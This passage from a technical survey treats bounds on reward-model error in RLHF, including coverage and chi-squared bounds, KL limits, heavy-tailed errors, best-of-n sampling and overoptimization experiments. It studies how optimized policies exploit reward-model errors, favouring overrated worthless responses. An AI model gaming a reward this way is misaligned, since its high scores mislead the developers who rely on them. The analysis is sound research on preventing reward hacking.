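If $\eta$ is 20%, a 34% limit on disagreement with labels becomes a 23% limit on disagreement with settled preferences. But real noise is unlikely to be this simple, since people are less reliable on close comparisons. If annotators share a bias, such as preferring longer answers, the reward model can learn the bias and the correction fails.

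Labels from language models have less random noise. *TaP* found that they agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. This agreement shows only that the labels are consistent, since similar models could be making the same mistakes.

### What pairwise error leaves out

Even with perfect labels, pairwise error measures only the order of two scores. Suppose three responses to a prompt have true scores of 0, 1 and 1.1, and the reward model gives them 0, 1 and 10. It orders every pair correctly, so its pairwise error is zero. But the gap between the second and third scores is now 9 instead of 0.1, and a policy trained on these scores would move much further from its starting point to produce the third response.

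A developer could catch this with a different test, which compares the reward model's predicted probabilities with fresh labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.1 means that people choose the better response 52% of the time, and a lead of 9 means more than 99.9%. The squared difference between a predicted probability and a label of 0 or 1 lies between 0 and 1, so the held-out bound applies to its average too. This would limit the error in the predicted choices, but it would limit the error in the scores only if the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

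Comparisons also cannot fix the overall level of the scores for a prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a term that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under a KL penalty. A reward model could add 5 to every answer about cooking and subtract 5 from every answer about medicine without changing its pairwise error. This is harmless when a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, but it matters if a developer uses the scores to compare different prompts or blocks every response that scores below a fixed level.

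Numerical ratings contain more information than comparisons, and Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of scores learned from them. It ignores any constant added to all the scores for one prompt. For a class of $M$ candidate reward functions, the bound is

$$\frac83\left(\frac{7F^2}{N_x} + \frac{12\sigma^2 + 8FR_{\max}}{N}\right)\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}.$$

$N_x$ is the number of prompts and $N$ is the total number of ratings. $F$ and $R_{\max}$ limit the size of the learned scores and the ratings, and $\sigma^2$ limits the noise. Suppose there are 25,000 prompts with four ratings each, or 100,000 ratings in total. All scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and there are $2^{1000}$ candidates, so 1,000 bits are enough to specify one. With $\sigma^2$ at its largest possible value of 0.25, the bound is about 0.22, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 guaranteed by giving every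 response the same score. The bound also assumes that one candidate matches the true reward up to a constant for each prompt.

### Repeated prompts and annotators

The worked example assumed 100,000 independent comparisons, but real datasets often reuse prompts. If a prompt is confusing, the reward model may misorder several pairs of responses to it, so those errors are not independent. If errors on pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, for example, averaging over six such pairs is only as precise as averaging over three independent ones.

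*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* scored AI judges against 600 labels, which came from five people each comparing the same 120 pairs of answers. The pairs covered only 20 prompts, and each answer appeared in two pairs. Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 5 points for 600 independent labels, 11 points for 120 and 27 points for 20. If we don't know how the labels are correlated, only the 27-point margin is safe for a claim about new prompts.

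To get a valid bound from grouped data, a developer can average the errors for each prompt and treat each average as one example. If the 100,000 comparisons consist of six for each of 16,667 prompts, the penalty for a 1,000-bit update rises from 5.9 to 14.5 points, and the limit rises from 34% to 42.5%. The longest update with a penalty under 20 points shrinks from 11,500 bits to about 1,900. Averaging treats the six comparisons as one, which is usually too pessimistic. Lee and colleagues get a tighter bound by separating the error into a part that shrinks with the number of prompts and a part that shrinks with the total number of ratings. More responses per prompt reduce only the second part, so they can't replace new prompts.

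Annotators cause the same problem, and there are far fewer of them. The 5,651 comparisons of research reports came from a pool of 16 experts. If the comparisons were otherwise independent, a held-out test on all of them would measure how well a reward model predicts this pool's judgements with a margin of 1.6 points. For experts in general, the independent units are the 16 people, so the margin would be 31 points even if the researchers had picked them at random and divided the work equally.

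Developers often cannot check for this. *Whose Gold?* reports that few datasets have several labels per comparison and also record who gave each one. PRISM, for instance, has only one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2 combines its annotators' scores without identifying them. Without such data, a developer can state a bound for the annotators who labeled the dataset but cannot tell how much it would change with different annotators.

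## What happens to a bound when a policy is optimized against the reward model?

A bound for familiar data assumes that the responses being scored are like the ones people labelled. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, and a reward model scores every response correctly except for one bad type, which makes up 1% of what the starting policy produces. These bad responses are worth 0, but the reward model scores them close to 1, above everything else. Its average error is about 0.01. About 2% of comparisons include a bad response, so its pairwise error is at most 2%, which would be an excellent result.

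Suppose 1% of responses to a prompt are bad, but the reward model scores them above all the others. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the simplest way to optimize against a reward model, a developer draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With 100 responses, the chance that none is bad is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, so the developer keeps a bad response 63% of the time. With 500 responses, the figure is 99%. If bad responses are rarer, it only takes more samples to reach the same rate. When one response in 10,000 is bad, 10,000 samples bring the figure back to 63%.

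Reinforcement learning has the same effect. Under the policy that maximizes the standard RLHF objective, each response's probability is its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the good responses all score 0.5, the bad ones score 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the bad responses become $e^5$, or about 148, times more likely relative to the good ones. Their share rises from 1% to 60%.

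### The coverage bound

The bound for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards left one quantity open when a learned reward model replaces the checker: the average amount by which the reward model overrates the policy's responses. Tang and colleagues limit this quantity by relating it to the error on the training distribution. Let $e = \hat r - r^*$ be the learned score minus the true reward, and let $w$ be the ratio of the probabilities that the policy-induced distribution $D_\theta$ and the training distribution $D_{\text{train}}$ give to a prompt and response. A response that has become ten times as common has a $w$ of 10. Weighting by $w$ turns an average over the old distribution into an average over the new one:

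$$\mathbb E_{D_\theta}[e] = \mathbb E_{D_{\text{train}}}[w\,e] \le \sqrt{\mathbb E_{D_{\text{train}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{D_{\text{train}}}[e^2]}.$$

The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-squares. The $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence between the two distributions is the average of $(w-1)^2$ over the training distribution. Because $w$ averages 1 there, the average of $w^2$ is $1+\chi^2$, and so

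$$\big|\mathbb E_{D_\theta}[\hat r] - \mathbb E_{D_\theta}[r^*]\big| \le \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{D_{\text{train}}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]}.$$

The first factor is the coverage coefficient, which equals 1 if the policy hasn't changed. If optimization moves the probabilities of a policy's two possible responses from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the coefficient is about 1.28. A root-mean-square error of 0.2 on the training distribution then means the average error on the new distribution can be as high as 0.26.

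The proof assumes that every response the policy can write had some chance of appearing in the labelled data. If people compared only short answers and the policy learns to write long ones, $w$ is undefined for the long ones and the theorem gives no bound.

#### Prompts and policies

Tang and colleagues show that the coverage coefficient is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and one for the change in the policy's responses to them:

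$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho_{\text{label}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}\Big)^2\Big]}, \qquad C_{\text{pol}} = \sup_x \sqrt{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big]}.$$

If programming questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts but 50% of what users send, and the mix is otherwise the same, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is 1.67. A developer can reduce it by labelling more programming questions, without changing the policy.

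The split can make the bound much looser, because $C_{\text{pol}}$ uses the coefficient of the worst prompt instead of an average over prompts. If a policy has changed on only one prompt in 10,000, and its coefficient on that prompt is 100, the split gives 100 for the whole policy, while the unsplit coefficient is only 1.41.

#### Why a pairwise bound does not help

The second factor in the coverage bound is the squared error against the true reward, which, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, usually cannot be determined from comparisons. A low pairwise error does not guarantee a low squared error. If the true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 and the reward model multiplies them all by ten, it orders every pair correctly, but its root-mean-square error is 0.52. This model is still harmless in best-of-$n$ sampling, because it always picks the truly best response. The reward model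 in the example with bad responses has a root-mean-square error of only 0.1, yet it picks a worthless response most of the time once $n$ reaches 69.

A developer could try to bound the pairwise error itself on the new distribution. A comparison counts as 0 or 1, so its square equals its value, and the root-mean-square is $\sqrt R$. If each pair contains two independent best-of-$n$ responses, the coefficient multiplying $\sqrt R$ is $n^2/(2n-1)$, as derived below. At $n=2$, the mildest possible optimization, the held-out limit of 26.2% from 10,000 comparisons rises to 68%. A sharper calculation of the worst case gives 59%, which is still vacuous. Even a reward model with a 5% pairwise error has a vacuous limit of 51% by $n=4$.

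### Working it out for best-of-$n$

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a good test case because its coverage coefficient does not depend on the prompt or the language model. Rank the starting policy's responses to a prompt by score, and let $u$ be the share of them that score below a given response. If there are no ties, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ independent draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, so this is the ratio $w$. The average of its square is

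$$\int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1},$$

which makes the coefficient $n/\sqrt{2n-1}$, or roughly $\sqrt{n/2}$ for large $n$. Averaging the logarithm of $w$ over the selected responses gives the KL divergence from the starting policy, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If there are ties and the developer breaks them at random, both numbers can only be lower. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive a formula for a whole family of divergences that includes both results.

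The table assumes the same prompts as in training, rewards between 0 and 1, and a root-mean-square error of 0.2 on the training distribution. The last column shows the actual average error of one such reward model. This model scores 4% of responses near 1 although they are worthless, and scores the rest correctly.

| $n$ | KL divergence, nats | Coverage coefficient | Limit on average error | Actual error in the 4% example |
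|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.51 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.87 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 5.03 | vacuous | 0.87 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 7.09 | vacuous | 0.98 |

Two rewards between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is vacuous from $n=50$, when the policy has moved only 2.9 nats. The change in prompts loosens the bound further. With five times as many programming questions as in the labelled data, the bound at $n=16$ rises from 0.57 to 0.96.

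### Could the errors really be that bad?

Cauchy–Schwarz is exact when the errors are proportional to $w$, so that the reward model overrates higher-scored responses more. For $n=4$, this means overrating the highest-scored response by 0.53 and the median response by 0.07. Such errors are possible, and a reward model with them would reach the limit of 0.30 exactly. For $n=16$, the highest-scored response would need an error of 1.11, which is impossible on this scale, so the true worst case is a little below 0.57, though the 4% example already reaches 0.48.

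A developer who knows the average absolute error can use it instead of the root-mean-square error to get another bound. Best-of-$n$ never makes any response more than $n$ times as common, so the new average error is at most $n$ times the old average absolute error. In the 1% example with $n=4$, this bound is 0.04, which is almost exactly the actual error, while the coverage bound is 0.15. At $n=100$ the coverage bound is tighter, at 0.71 compared with 1, and the actual error is 0.63.

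Real reward models might have milder errors, for instance errors unrelated to their scores, and selection would then do much less damage. But a theorem that uses only the root-mean-square error cannot assume this. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how much damage is possible. They measure regret, the amount by which the true reward of the chosen response falls short, on average, of what some better policy would earn. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a regret of at most order

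$$\frac{C^*}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, if $n$ is large enough compared with $C^*$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses, and $C^*$ is $1+\chi^2$ for the better policy. The first term falls as $n$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second rises, because it is also more likely to include an overrated one. Huang and colleagues show that the second term is not just a weakness of the proof. For any $n$ above a constant, they construct a case where the regret really is of order $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, up to logarithms.

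The best choice of $n$ balances the two terms, but the regret then shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the guaranteed regret by a factor of about 100. Choosing $n$ well also requires knowing $\varepsilon$ and $C^*$, which can differ between prompts.

Other methods can do better than best-of-$n$, but only up to a point. Huang and colleagues prove that, for $C^*$ of 16 or more, any algorithm that chooses responses with the reward model has regret of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*}\,\varepsilon$ in some cases. With $C^*=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, that is half the reward scale. A low squared error on familiar data therefore cannot guarantee good results from optimization unless good responses were already fairly common.

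### What a KL limit does and does not control

RLHF normally limits the KL divergence instead of the coverage coefficient. Both depend on $w$. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln w$ over the new policy's responses, and $1+\chi^2$ is the average of $w$ itself over the same responses. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithm, so

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2} \ge e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

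The KL divergence therefore sets a minimum for the coefficient. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats has a coefficient of at least 148. With a root-mean-square error of 0.2, the coverage bound is vacuous for every policy with a KL divergence of more than 3.2 nats, regardless of the optimization method.

There is no corresponding maximum. Suppose a policy behaves like the starting policy 99% of the time and gives one particular rare response the other 1%. If $q$ is the starting policy's probability of giving that response, the new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is roughly $0.01\ln(0.01/q)$, and its $\chi^2$ divergence is roughly $0.01^2/q$.

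| Starting probability $q$ | KL divergence, nats | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.08 | 10 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0.40 | 100 million |

Probabilities like these are common for text. A response of a few hundred tokens can have a probability far below $10^{-20}$, because the response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

#### Bounded and light-tailed errors

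The coefficient can be huge even when the average error is small. If the reward model's error on any response is at most 1, a response that the policy gives 1% of the time adds at most 0.01 to the average error, whatever $q$ is. A bound based on KL divergence accounts for this, but the coverage bound does not.

In the example where 1% of the starting policy's responses are bad, sorting responses into "bad" and "other" cannot increase the KL divergence between the optimized and starting policies. The optimized policy's share $q$ of bad responses must therefore satisfy $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,0.01) \le \mathrm{KL}$, where kl is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $q$ and 0.01. A KL limit of 0.1 nats keeps the bad share below about 8%, and a limit of 1 nat keeps it below 36%. At 4.6 nats, which is $\ln 100$, every response could be bad. A strict KL limit therefore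 guarantees a low share of bad responses in this example, if the developer knows the starting share.

For unbounded errors, the change of measure from the proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem gives, for any positive $t$,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[e] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,t e}\big]}{t},$$

where the first $e$ inside the exponential average is the number 2.718 and the second is the reward error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the best choice of $t$ gives a limit of $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. With $s=0.2$, a policy that has moved 2 nats has an average error of at most 0.4. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for light-tailed distributions, in which large values become rare at least exponentially fast. If the KL divergence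 is limited, the average can rise only by a limited amount, and the rise goes to zero as the divergence does.

These limits concern the size of the error and do not correct it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection to KL control, calling it "a last-resort hedge". It also notes that some recent methods for training models to reason have dropped the KL term. One of these methods used rewards from fixed rules, which are more trustworthy than learned rewards. A developer who dropped the KL term while using a learned reward model would have no limit on either divergence.

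### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL argument fails if the average of $e^{te}$ is infinite for every positive $t$. This happens when the error distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Suppose the reward model overrates a response from the starting policy by more than $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for $t$ of at least 1. Errors above a million then occur once in $10^{18}$ responses and average 1.5 million. If a new policy produces them once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behaves as before, the average error rises by 15, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is about $10^{-5}\ln(10^{13})$, or 0.0003 nats. If the new policy instead produces errors above a billion once in 100 million responses,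 the average error still rises by 15, but the divergence is less than a millionth of a nat.

This does not work with a light tail. If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, raising the average by 10 in this way would take nearly 10 nats, no matter how large $t$ was.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, which build a response one token at a time and receive a score at the end. If the true reward has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence means its average has hardly changed. The score can therefore rise without limit while the responses are no better on average than before. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

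The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on the divergence. Once scores are very high, making a rare exploit more extreme raises the average score without increasing the divergence, so using the allowed divergence for good answers to other prompts raises the score less.

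#### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

The available evidence suggests light tails. Kwa and colleagues had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores were approximately normally distributed. A smaller reward model gave a similar result on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

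A sample of 16,000 can't reveal much about responses rarer than one in 5,000, so they also ran an automatic search for token sequences with high scores. The best sequence it found scored only 2.24, and its probability under Llama was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. A policy that produced only the highest-scored one in 600,000 of Llama's responses would have the same divergence and gain far more. The coverage coefficient of the policy with the 1% exploit would be about $10^{289}$, which would make the coverage bound useless even though the policy gains almost nothing from the exploit.

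These tests measured scores, not errors, and failing to find an extreme score doesn't prove that none exists. Developers can avoid infinite averages by clipping scores to a fixed range. But if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with profits from trading shares, clipping creates a new error by hiding the size of the largest gains and losses.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no maximum. The optimal policy then favours high true rewards just as it would without the errors. Light tails alone do not guarantee that optimization succeeds. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward, and they suggest this is why experiments find overoptimization even in light-tailed reward models.

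It isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true reward, either. In their counterexample, the true reward $V$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is zero when $V$ is outside the range from −1 to 1, and follows a normal distribution with variance 4 when $V$ is inside it. A very high score is then far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an excellent response. As the score rises, the true reward of the selected responses approaches 1 instead of growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the argument is unaffected.)

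#### Limits for heavy tails

Zhang, Li and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order. Order 1 is the KL divergence and order 2 is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, so a limit on order 2 is a limit on the coverage coefficient. Higher orders give more weight to responses that optimization has made much more common. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a limit on any order above 1 keeps the average score finite for a broad class of heavy tails, including some for which a KL limit does not.

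The guarantee is mainly qualitative. For tails that shrink like $e^{-\sqrt t}$ and a divergence of order 2, the formula's upper limit on the rise in average score is at least 8.9 times a constant measuring the scores' spread, even when the policy has not changed and the true rise is zero.

They also show that best-of-$n$ sampling is safer than a KL limit suggests. For the same tails, the highest of $n$ scores grows only like $(\ln n)^2$. Best-of-$n$ can make a response at most $n$ times as common, whereas the policy with errors above a million made some responses ten trillion times as common. But mixing best-of-$n$ with random sampling can undo this protection. Suppose a system draws $n$ candidates, returns the best with probability $1/\ln n$, and otherwise returns one at random. As $n$ increases from a million to a trillion, its KL divergence stays below 1 nat while its average score nearly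 doubles, and the score keeps growing without limit as $n$ increases further.

### Penalizing $\chi^2$ instead

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a lower bound on the true reward that uses the correlation between scores and true rewards instead of the squared error. Let $c$ be this correlation on the starting policy's responses. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the rise in the average score after optimization and $\Delta^*$ the rise in the average true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the starting policy. If $c$ is positive, then

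$$\Delta^* \ge \frac1c\Big(\hat\Delta - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The proof again uses Cauchy–Schwarz. When the score and the true reward are both standardized under the starting policy, the score minus $c$ times the true reward has mean zero and variance $1-c^2$ under that policy. After optimization, the mean of this difference can therefore be at most $\sqrt{(1-c^2)\chi^2}$, and any rise in the mean score beyond that must come from the true reward.

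For best-of-$n$, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is $(n-1)/\sqrt{2n-1}$. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the correlation is 0.9. With 16 candidates, the average score rises by 1.77 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees a rise of 0.66 in the true reward. With 50 candidates the guaranteed rise is only 0.11, and with 60 there is no guaranteed rise. If the correlation is 0.5, the guarantee ends at six candidates. The true reward may well keep rising after the guarantee ends, and it always does if it and the score are jointly normal.

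The bound covers whether optimization has improved the responses, which is what the developer wants to know. The developer can measure the rise in score and estimate the divergence, but finding $c$ requires true rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a reward model that generalizes well on familiar data should have a high correlation, but a bound on pairwise error does not give the correlation's value.

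The theorem suggests subtracting a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the score during training. This penalizes making rare responses more common much more heavily than a KL penalty does. If training makes a response a million times as common, the KL divergence weights its new probability by $\ln 10^6$, or about 13.8, while the $\chi^2$ divergence weights it by about a million.

Huang and colleagues use a related penalty to choose among sampled responses. Their method multiplies a response's starting probability by $\max\{0, (r-\lambda)/\beta\}$, with $\lambda$ set so that the probabilities add up to 1, whereas a KL penalty multiplies it by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. In the example where 1% of responses are bad and $\beta$ is 0.1, the bad share rises to 6% instead of 60%. However, the same $\beta$ does not mean the same strength of penalty, and an excellent response would also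 gain less. With the right $\beta$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{C^*}\,\varepsilon$, which matches the lower limit for any algorithm up to a constant, and drawing more samples does not make the guarantee worse. A KL penalty can fail to achieve this whatever its strength. But the right $\beta$ depends on $C^*$ and $\varepsilon$, and the developer normally knows neither.

In practice, the difference between KL and $\chi^2$ penalties may be small. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. After training, the median score over five runs was 9.16 with no penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best $\chi^2$ penalty. The gap between the last two medians is smaller than the variation among the KL runs, though the $\chi^2$ runs were more consistent.

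For a system that takes many steps, such as an agent using tools, the developer's choice of which distributions to compare when measuring divergence also matters, because small changes at each step can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found policies that chose doses much like the starting policy's but left patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Their theorem therefore uses the distribution of the situations a policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. For a chatbot that gives a single response, this is the same as the distribution of responses.

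### A bound with the true reward

Some generalization results for RLHF avoid the coverage coefficient by assuming that the reward is already correct. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that the gap in reward on new prompts between a policy trained on $n$ prompts and the best possible policy shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The proof uses stability, meaning that replacing one training prompt barely changes the trained policy's performance, so the policy cannot depend much on which prompts it was trained on.

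They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, and that training uses this true reward. They also assume "feature coverage", meaning that the features of any new prompt and response are almost entirely combinations of features already seen on the training prompts. The remainder must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$. This coverage concerns variety among prompts and doesn't limit how much more common a response has become.

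The bound is also loose for moderate samples. If the features and the true weights are vectors of length at most 1, rewards lie between −1 and 1. With 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the term for random prompt sampling is 0.31 by itself. Li and colleagues' simulations with 24 and 32 features agreed with the $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

With a learned reward model, the argument could show only that high scores carry over to new prompts, as with the bound for verifiable rewards. Even perfectly stable training could teach the policy to produce the 1% of responses that the reward model overrates.

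## How do reward models behave in experiments when they are optimized against?

The coverage bound can become vacuous by best-of-50 because it allows for the most damaging pattern of errors, but trained reward models may have less damaging ones. Testing this requires the true reward of a policy's responses at many stages of optimization, and paying people to judge so many responses would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a second reward model instead of people.

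### The gold-reward experiment

The substitute was a reward model with 6 billion weights from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. Its score, the gold reward, counts as the truth within the experiment. Gao and colleagues used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on 90,000 of these labeled pairs, then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion weights against each one, either by best-of-$n$ sampling or by reinforcement learning.

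With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. They call this overoptimization. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward, in standard deviations, closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

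The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Each curve rises faster at first when $\alpha$ is larger, and declines earlier and more steeply when $\beta$ is larger. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at 1.25 standard deviations when the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. With 60,000 samples, the gain is still 1.16. It falls to zero only at 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples.

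Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), before running the experiment with up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The formula also fitted the new data. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small changes, because its slope at zero is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the reward model's own score.

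Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak gold reward for a given size. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold reward, but making one pass over four times as many improved it substantially. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started higher, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

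Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement or the same amount of overoptimization. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be badly wrong for the other. At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the reward model's score but left the gold reward unchanged, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The result is compatible with Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, in which a KL penalty prevented a collapse, because stopping early can also prevent one.

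### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that policies trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) overoptimize even though they have no fixed reward model to exploit. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL penalty. They then measured how often GPT-4 judged the summaries better than human-written ones.

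As the KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-weight models performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest declined little or not at all with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, however, so the precise formula is less certain than the general shape.

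Rafailov and colleagues also measured how accurately each policy's implicit reward model classified preferences. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

### How much more data can help

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion weights, and the reward models they trained have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and they paired these responses to make 300,000 comparisons. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts by selecting the response to which it gave the highest score from up to 8,192 candidates.

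For each number of comparisons $M$, they recorded the largest average gain in gold reward over the values of $n$ they tried. This peak gain grew approximately as $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to ten models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth proportional to $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for growth proportional to $M$. It explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation across all ten settings, including those where they reweighted responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and those where noise reversed a third of the labels.

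This is strong evidence for slow growth, but weaker evidence for the square root. Growth proportional to $\ln M$ explained 99.0% in the case above and did slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range, though tests on the two larger models with noiseless labels favoured the square root. Also, every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the benefit of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts.

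#### The upper bound

Aouad and colleagues derive the square root from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons between responses chosen without knowing their rewards, and a KL budget of $K$ nats. The average gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy then satisfies

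$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ is the earlier change-of-measure limit for normally distributed errors, applied here to rewards.

The other part comes from counting relevant responses. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gives an average gain of zero. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response among those compared, and the highest of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ on average. The 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

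The table shows the limit on the gain, in units of $\sigma$, when the KL budget is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | Limit if 1% of responses are relevant | Limit if 0.1% are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 300,000 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 30 million | 5.2 | 4.7 |

Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of 8.0 nats, which gives a limit of 4.0. With 300,000 comparisons, the tighter limit is therefore the KL budget in the first column and the data in the second. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in line with $\ln(pM)$. A developer can use this to decide how fast to raise the budget but not where to set it, because nobody knows $p$ for real prompts.

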